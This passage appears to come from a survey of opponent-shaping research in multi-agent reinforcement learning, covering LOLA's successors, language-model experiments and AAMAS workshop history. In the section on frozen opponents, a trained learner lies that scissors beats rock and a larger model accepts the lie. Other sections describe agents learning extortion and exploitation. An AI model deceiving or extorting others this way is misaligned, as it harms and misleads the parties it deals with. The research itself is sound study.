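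Zhao and colleagues showed that LOLA's step depends on which parameters describe a policy, even when the behaviour is identical. In the worked example, if agent 1 describes agent 2's policy by v = 2q instead of q, both factors of the added term halve, so the term shrinks from 3η to 0.75η. With η = 0.5, the total slope on p changes from +1 to −0.125, and agent 1 reciprocates less. The slope of −0.125 is correct if agent 2 learns by adjusting v, but an agent that has seen only moves can't tell whether it does.

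Proximal LOLA (POLA), an alternative to LOLA, measures the size of an update by how much it changes behaviour. Agent 1 looks for the policy with the best return after the opponent's update, minus a penalty for changing its own action probabilities. Agent 1 assumes that the opponent updates in the same way. The exact solution doesn't depend on how the policies are parameterised, but it is usually too hard to compute, so POLA approximates it with many small gradient steps.

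In a prisoner's dilemma equivalent to the one in the 2018 paper, LOLA agents with neural networks cooperated 15 percent of the time in the first round and 41 percent of the time after mutual cooperation, compared with 68 and 99 percent for POLA agents. In a corrected Coin Game, LOLA agents quickly learned to defect all the time, while POLA agents came close to the best cooperative score and still defected against an opponent that always defected. POLA also worked when agents had to infer their opponents' policies, though slightly less well in the Coin Game. Zhao and colleagues used larger networks and a different way of estimating LOLA's derivatives, so their Coin Game results for LOLA aren't directly comparable with the original ones.

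Even when it infers the opponent's policy, LOLA needs the opponent's payoffs and an assumption about how the opponent learns. DUOS, a method by Lee and colleagues, needs neither when it is used. It trains a separate network to act as the learning rule. After each match, this network takes the agent's own experience and payoffs as input and adjusts the agent's policy.

DUOS came first of nine methods in a prisoner's dilemma tournament, averaging 2.18 points per round where mutual cooperation earned each player 3 points per round. LOLA with opponent modelling came second with 1.96. DUOS agents cooperated with copies of themselves in 99.8 percent of the final rounds. In the Coin Game, however, the learned rule was nearly identical to an ordinary policy-gradient update and showed no sign of opponent shaping.

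### The naive opponent and the second derivatives

LOLA assumes that its opponent is naive, which is false whenever two LOLA agents meet. Second-order LOLA assumes that its opponent is a first-order LOLA agent, so two second-order agents also misjudge each other. Zhao and colleagues describe another fix, COLA, which learns a pair of update rules that correctly predict each other. COLA still depends on how each policy is parameterised.

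The matrix ∇₁∇₂V² is another obstacle. It has 25 entries for two policies with five parameters each, but 100 million for two networks with 10,000 parameters each. An agent can avoid writing out the whole matrix, but estimates of second derivatives from sampled play are still noisy. POLA requires more computation because it repeatedly differentiates through the opponent's simulated learning steps.

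In *LOQA*, Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024) avoided simulating the opponent's learning. They assumed that the opponent favors actions with higher value to itself, choosing action b in state s with probability proportional to exp Q²(s, b), where Q² is the opponent's action-value function. The opponent cooperates half the time if cooperating and defecting are worth the same to it, and 73 percent of the time if the agent's retaliation makes defecting worth one point less. The agent can therefore shape the opponent by changing how much each action is worth to it, which requires only first derivatives.

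In a Coin Game on a 3-by-3 grid, LOQA agents averaged 0.3 points per step when playing each other, compared with 0.35 for unconditional cooperators. Training LOQA took two hours on one graphics processor, and training POLA took eight. Retaliation takes more steps on larger grids, but every LOQA run met the strictest test of reciprocity on grids up to 6 by 6, while no POLA run met it on grids larger than 3 by 3. LOQA makes an assumption about how the opponent acts instead of how it learns, and Aghajohari and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot shape opponents that violate this assumption.

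### Aligning advantages

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced shaping to a small change in the ordinary policy gradient. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the agent's average in that situation, and a positive advantage makes the action more likely. Advantage Alignment replaces agent 1's advantage at time t with

A¹ₜ + βγ (Σₖ₍ₖ<ₜ₎ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹ₖ) A²ₜ

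The sum in brackets adds up agent 1's earlier advantages, which measures how well the interaction has gone for it so far. A²ₜ indicates whether the current moves are good for agent 2, and β sets the strength of the shaping. Suppose cooperating lowers agent 1's advantage by one point and raises agent 2's by one, with β and γ set to 1. If agent 1's past advantages sum to 2, the total is −1 + 2 = 1, and cooperation becomes more likely. If they sum to −2, the total is −1 − 2 = −3, and cooperation becomes less likely. The agent learns to return good treatment and punish bad treatment, much as in tit-for-tat.

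Duque and colleagues proved that LOLA's added term can also be written as a sum of products of the two agents' advantages. The proof assumes that agent 2's probabilities can be adjusted independently for every action and situation, which isn't generally true of neural networks. LOQA's term has the same form as Advantage Alignment's apart from a scaling factor. The three methods make different assumptions about the opponent, but all reward an agent for linking the other's gains to its own.

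The newer methods have been harder to reproduce than LOLA. Lee and colleagues matched LOQA's published prisoner's dilemma result in one of three runs with the paper's settings, and in none of three with the released code's settings. They failed in all six attempts with Advantage Alignment. They had to rebuild that experiment because its code was unavailable, so an undocumented detail could explain the failure.

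### Shaping with language models

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained pairs of copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, on repeated matrix games. One copy, the shaper, updated only after its opponent had updated several times, so it could learn how its behaviour affected the opponent's learning. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper earned 3.96 points per round and its naive opponent 0.10, while two naive learners playing each other earned 1 each. In Stag Hunt, a shaper raised both players' average from 1.30 to 3.96. Whether the shaper exploited or helped its opponent depended on the game's incentives. The agents could choose between only two moves.

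*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* gives stronger evidence that shaping can produce cooperation that resists exploitation. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues considered LOLA impractical for large language models because its computational requirements grow with the square of the number of parameters, so they adapted Advantage Alignment. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B eight times on each of three games, including a prisoner's dilemma with neutrally labelled moves.

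In the most complex game, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins. Each privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, while the other values each at 1. The players exchange messages and then submit demands at the same time. Honest players who give all the coins to whoever values them more average 50 points each. If both demand everything, they split the coins equally and average 27.5.

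| Players in Trust-and-Split | First player's average | Second player's average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two naive learners | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Two agents trained on the sum of rewards | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Sum-of-rewards agent and naive learner | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment agent and naive learner | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Agents trained on the sum of rewards cooperated best but were the easiest to exploit. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment gained somewhat less from cooperation but lost little to greedy players. They also exploited unconditional cooperators to some extent, earning 44.9 to the cooperators' 37.1. When Piche and colleagues removed the shaping term by setting β to zero, every run produced greedy agents.

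They also froze a trained agent and let a new naive learner train against it. The learner came to cooperate because cooperating earned it the most reward. Against a frozen copy of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort, the learner came to exploit its opponent. The learner sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this.

Advantage Alignment is still unreliable. Two of its eight runs ended in greedy play, and all three attempts to train another model, Olmo 3 7B, on Trust-and-Split broke down into malformed output. Training also requires the other agent's advantages, and therefore information about its rewards. The finished agent doesn't need this information, but competing companies training their own agents would have to share or estimate it.

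## How DeepMind and Oxford researchers used AAMAS and its learning workshop

The 2017 paper's five authors all worked at DeepMind. LOLA's six authors came from Oxford, OpenAI, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley. Much of the work on LOLA took place at OpenAI, and an Oxford-Google DeepMind scholarship helped fund it. Researchers from DeepMind and Oxford later brought further work on both themes to AAMAS, and several of them spoke at its Adaptive and Learning Agents workshop (ALA).

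### A workshop for unfinished work

ALA covers agents that learn or adapt, alone or in groups. Its topics include reinforcement learning, game theory, trust, reputation and learning to cooperate, and the organisers also invite biologists, economists and cognitive scientists. Under the ALA (2018) call for papers, researchers could submit original work of up to eight pages, including work that the main conferences had accepted only as a poster or extended abstract, as well as shorter papers on preliminary results or future directions.

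ALA also welcomes papers that AAMAS has rejected. In 2020 it encouraged authors to attach the reviews they had received. By 2024 it required the reviews, along with a file marking what had changed since, and it kept that rule for 2026. One source of papers may shrink, because in 2027 AAMAS is replacing extended abstracts with "Findings", which are full-length papers that make a narrower contribution.

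None of the nine people on the 2026 steering committee is listed at DeepMind or Oxford. The closest link is Karl Tuyls, who is listed at Liverpool and has served since at least 2018. He co-wrote DeepMind's 2017 study of common-pool resources and its 2018 paper on inequity aversion.

Thore Graepel, a co-author of the 2017 paper, gave an invited talk at that year's workshop. According to the abstract ALA published, he argued that the richest environment for a learning agent is a collection of other evolving agents. Sequential social dilemmas were one of his three examples from DeepMind, along with the self-play that trained the Go program AlphaGo and a method for evolving paths through a large neural network. He presented them as part of a route to more capable AI.

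The two LOLA authors who spoke later chose other subjects. Shimon Whiteson's 2018 talk was called "Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning", a phrase that usually refers to agents that share a goal and so have no incentive to defect. Bei Peng, a former member of his Oxford lab, used the same title at ALA in 2022 for a talk about agents pursuing a common goal. Jakob Foerster, by then at Facebook, spoke in 2020 about Hanabi, a card game in which all players win or lose together. The invitations show that the organisers valued these researchers but are weak evidence that the workshop was a centre for work on social dilemmas.

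The contributed papers are closer to the theme. The 2018 programme included a talk on cooperation in sequential prisoner's dilemmas by Weixun Wang and colleagues. In 2020 Jiachen Yang, DeepMind's Edward Hughes and four others presented "Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents", which introduced LIO, the method that Altmann and colleagues later compared with DRIVE. The paper also appeared at the machine learning conference NeurIPS later that year. Doina Precup co-wrote another 2020 paper, on redistributing rewards among agents. She had been a keynote speaker at the main conference a year earlier, when AAMAS listed her at both McGill and DeepMind. The 2022 workshop included a paper on agents that trade shares in each other's rewards.

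Interest at the workshop has not grown steadily. None of the 30 papers ALA accepted in 2025 mentions social dilemmas or opponent shaping in its title, although Sandip Sen's invited talk covered cooperation in dilemmas with many players.

### Evolving a concern for others

Hughes and colleagues had found their weights for guilt and envy by trying out many combinations. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, an AAMAS paper written entirely at DeepMind, let such motives evolve instead. In Cleanup and Harvest, agent i learned from the reward

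rᵢ = rᵢᴱ + vᵀσ(Wᵀfᵢ + b)

Here rᵢᴱ is the ordinary reward from the game. The list fᵢ contains one number for each of the five players, with agent i's own number first. In the more successful version, each number is a running total of that player's recent rewards, in which a reward loses half its weight after about 27 steps. The added term is the output of the reward network, a neural network that takes these numbers as input and has two hidden units (σ sets negative values to zero). Depending on W, v and b, this term can increase an agent's reward when other players do well, decrease it or leave it unchanged.

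The agents learned from this combined reward during play, while W, v and b evolved more slowly across a population of 50 agents. The training system copied the more successful versions and made small random changes to them.

Selecting agents for their own success does not favour altruism. In Cleanup, an agent that is rewarded when other players are leaves the orchard to clean, and free-riders eat the apples that its cleaning allows to grow. The free-riders score higher, so their reward networks spread. When Wang and colleagues grouped players at random and gave each its own reward network, the groups did no better in Cleanup than agents without reward networks, which earned nothing. In Harvest, they did only moderately better.

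Two changes solved the problem. The first grouped players by how cooperative they had recently been, so that altruists mostly met other altruists. This worked well, but only for agents with reward networks, and it depended on an honest public signal of cooperativeness. The second gave all five players in an episode the same reward network. The training system evaluated that network by the group's total reward and each player's policy by that player's own reward. Even with random grouping, these agents did as well as agents in the sorted groups and agents with hand-built inequity aversion.

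Agents evolved different motives in the two games. In Cleanup, it was enough for them to find other players' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, the evolved networks had two large weights of opposite sign, perhaps because agents also had to keep others from picking too much.

Every agent knew exactly what the others had earned, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. Agents with the shared network also never met any with a selfish one, so the experiment doesn't show whether they could resist exploitation. Selecting on the group's total builds the common interest into training. A designer who controls every agent can do that, but competing owners would have little reason to.

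### Shaping as a game of its own

The Oxford researchers kept each agent's own reward and looked for better ways to influence other learners. LOLA considers only the opponent's next update, and looking many updates ahead would require derivatives through all of them. In 2022 Chris Lu and other members of Foerster's research group presented Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS) at ICML, another machine learning conference. It treats shaping as a second game, the meta-game, in which one move lasts a whole episode of the original game:

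1. The meta-agent observes what happened in the previous episode.
2. It chooses the parameters of the policy it will use in the next one.
3. That policy plays a full episode against the opponent.
4. The opponent learns from the episode and changes its own policy.
5. After a fixed number of episodes, called a trial, an optimiser adjusts the meta-agent to raise its total reward over the whole trial.

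A sacrifice in an early episode can be worthwhile if it teaches the opponent something useful for later episodes. The optimiser can be an evolution strategy, which tries many slightly altered copies of the meta-agent and moves towards those that scored well. It doesn't need derivatives or access to the opponent's parameters, but it needs a great many opponents to practise on, since each trial starts with a new one.

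M-FOS cooperated with copies of itself in the iterated prisoner's dilemma but exploited every other method. As the Cooperative AI Foundation explains, it learned a form of extortion, a strategy that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. An extortioner defects when its opponent defects and usually, but not always, cooperates when its opponent cooperates. The opponent still does best by cooperating, but always ends up with less than the extortioner.

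M-FOS averaged −0.71 per round, compared with −1 for mutual cooperation, even against an opponent that could see its next policy and look for the best response. If that opponent always cooperated, M-FOS must have cooperated 71 percent of the time. The opponent would then have averaged 0.71 × (−1) + 0.29 × (−3) = −1.58, which is better than the −2 for mutual defection. When Lu and colleagues rewarded M-FOS for the average of both players' payoffs, it led its opponents to full cooperation.

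### Shaper

M-FOS uses two policies, one for the meta-game and one for the game itself. Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, reduced these to a single recurrent neural network called Shaper. The authors, from Oxford, University College London and DeepMind, presented the paper at AAMAS in Auckland.

A recurrent network carries a hidden state, a running summary of what it has observed, from each step to the next. Ordinary agents clear it after every episode, but Shaper clears it only after a whole trial. Shaper's hidden state can therefore hold both what Khan and colleagues call history (what has happened in the current episode) and what they call context (how the opponent has changed between episodes). An agent needs history to retaliate and context to detect how its opponent is learning. In one test, the opponent stopped learning after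 two episodes, which made it safe to exploit. Shaper detected this and averaged −0.8 per round, while a version without context averaged −1.25.

Khan and colleagues compared Shaper with M-FOS and with the Good Shepherd, a similar method whose agent has no memory of its own. The first score in each pair below is for the agent named on the left, and the second is for a naive learner that started from scratch.

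| Agent | Prisoner's dilemma, per round | Coin Game, per episode | IPD in the Matrix, per episode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shaper | −0.1, −2.8 | 4.63, −3.35 | 22.44, 21.49 |
| M-FOS | −0.6, −2.3 | 3.13, 2.27 | 15.49, 23.88 |
| Good Shepherd | −1.0, −1.3 | 5.44, −4.17 | 16.16, 24.35 |
| Another naive learner | −2.0, −2.0 | 0.47, 0.26 | 5.56, 5.56 |

"IPD in the Matrix" is a grid game from Melting Pot. Players collect Cooperate and Defect coins, and when one player hits the other with a beam, both receive prisoner's dilemma payoffs based on the coins they hold. For example, a player with one Cooperate coin and three Defect coins cooperates with 25 percent probability.

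Shaper began each trial by picking up almost every coin, especially the Defect coins. Its partner was left with mostly Cooperate coins, earned some reward from them and learned to prefer them. Both players ended up with about four times what two naive learners earned. Their joint total of 43.93 was the highest of any pair in the comparison, although the partner did slightly better against M-FOS or the Good Shepherd. Shaper succeeded partly by controlling what its partner could pick up, which only some environments allow.

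When Khan and colleagues trained M-FOS with a standard policy-gradient method instead of an evolution strategy, its score in this game fell from 15.49 to 7.42. They also had trained shapers play each other. Two Shapers earned about 16.5 each. Shaper earned 28.61 against the Good Shepherd, which earned 20.23, but only 7.32 against M-FOS, which earned 5.08.

### What the Coin Game scores show

In the Coin Game, Shaper gained 4.63 while its partner lost 3.35. The partner would have done better against another naive learner, and the joint total of 1.28 was far below the 5.40 that M-FOS and its partner earned. Khan and colleagues report that Shaper first encouraged its partner to collect only coins of its own colour, then took more and more of the partner's coins. It still left the partner's coins alone about a quarter of the time, probably because a partner that never got anything back would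 have learned to defect.

The prisoner's dilemma scores were even more lopsided. Shaper's partner averaged −2.8 per round, although it could have guaranteed itself at least −2 by always defecting. In strict extortion, the victim can do no better than cooperate, but these learners had a better option and didn't find it in time. The Cooperative AI Foundation gives the same explanation for M-FOS's victims, whose learning steps were too small to reach the best response.

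The same method, trained only on its own reward, produced nearly equal gains in one game and severe exploitation in two others. In all three, the players' combined reward was higher than that of two naive learners. Khan and colleagues conclude that shaping tends to find "more prosocial solutions" than naive learning in complex grid games. This conclusion fits IPD in the Matrix, but it fits the Coin Game only if a higher total counts as prosocial no matter how the players divide it.

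Khan and colleagues also found two flaws in the Coin Game as a test of shaping. One is that an agent can score well through skill rather than by influencing its opponent. Late in training, an experienced agent repeatedly plays beginners and can reach every coin first, so the beginners never learn anything. Khan and colleagues reduced this problem by giving each player a view centred on itself. They also ran a control in which a fully trained naive agent played beginners. It scored only 0.70 to the beginners' −0.30, so skill alone cannot explain Shaper's 4.63.

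The other flaw is harder to fix. An agent normally needs memory to punish a defector, but in the Coin Game the current position of the pieces often reveals who defected. If both players and a coin are on the same square, the players have almost certainly just raced for a coin, and one of them was trying to take a coin of the other's colour. The only other explanation is a coincidence at the start of an episode, which has a probability of 0.12 percent. This is how the Good Shepherd could outscore Shaper without any memory. A high score in the Coin Game is therefore poor evidence that an agent can track and respond to behaviour over time, which the grid version of the dilemma was supposed to test. The criticism also applies to the Coin Game results for LOLA's other successors.

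### Where the later work appeared

Most of the follow-up research went to larger conferences on machine learning or on AI in general. Inequity aversion appeared at NeurIPS in 2018 and M-FOS at ICML in 2022. Advantage Alignment appeared at ICLR in 2025, followed there in 2026 by the language-model experiments of Garcia Segura and colleagues and the test suite SocialJax by Guo and colleagues. *LOPT*, by Hua, Gao and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025), describes a method for learning a Pigovian tax, a charge that makes agents bear the cost of the harm they do to others. Hongyuan Zha, one of its co-authors, had also worked on the LIO paper at the 2020 workshop.

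Outside AAMAS, Leibo and three co-authors presented *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* at IJCAI, a general AI conference, in 2025. The paper estimates what share of their rewards players would have to exchange before selfish and collective interests coincide.

AAMAS published the definition of sequential social dilemmas and the learning rule, LOLA, that this research starts from, but it is hard to tell how much the conference spread them and how much online preprints did. Wang and colleagues' AAMAS 2019 paper, for example, cites the 2017 preprint of LOLA instead of the conference version. The conference's clearest contribution has been to keep publishing work on these problems, including papers that test or correct earlier methods, as the Shaper paper did with the Coin Game.

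*Fairness over Equality*, a full paper at AAMAS 2026, does the same for inequity aversion. Its example is a prisoner's dilemma in which one prisoner has a previous conviction and serves five extra years whatever happens. If that prisoner defects and the other cooperates, the defector serves five years and the cooperator three. An agent that compares raw outcomes would treat the defector as the victim. The paper proposes placing each player's result on a scale from that player's own worst outcome (0) to their best (1). The defector then scores 1 and the cooperator 0, and mutual cooperation gives both players 0.67. In games with unequal players, the corrected methods led to cooperation faster than the originals.

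The same meeting included DRIVE, as a three-page extended abstract, and a short paper titled *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chiva Gil, 2026). Chiva Gil plans to test reputation systems without the usual assumptions that agents see everything and that a central authority assigns reputations.

These papers were a small part of the conference. In *The 25th International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems (AAMAS 2026)*, Papadopoulos (2025) reported 1,455 full submissions, about 50 percent more than the previous record. According to AAMAS's *Welcome Message from the Chairs* (2026), reviewers considered 1,359 of them and accepted 338 as full papers. Learning and adaptation was the largest area, with 385 submissions, and one of the most selective, with 18 percent accepted as full papers. AAMAS counted more than 950 participants,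 also a record, and more than 170 at ALA, one of the most popular of the 17 workshops. Google DeepMind was among the sponsors, and Oxford's Michael Wooldridge gave a keynote on rethinking multi-agent systems in the era of large language models.
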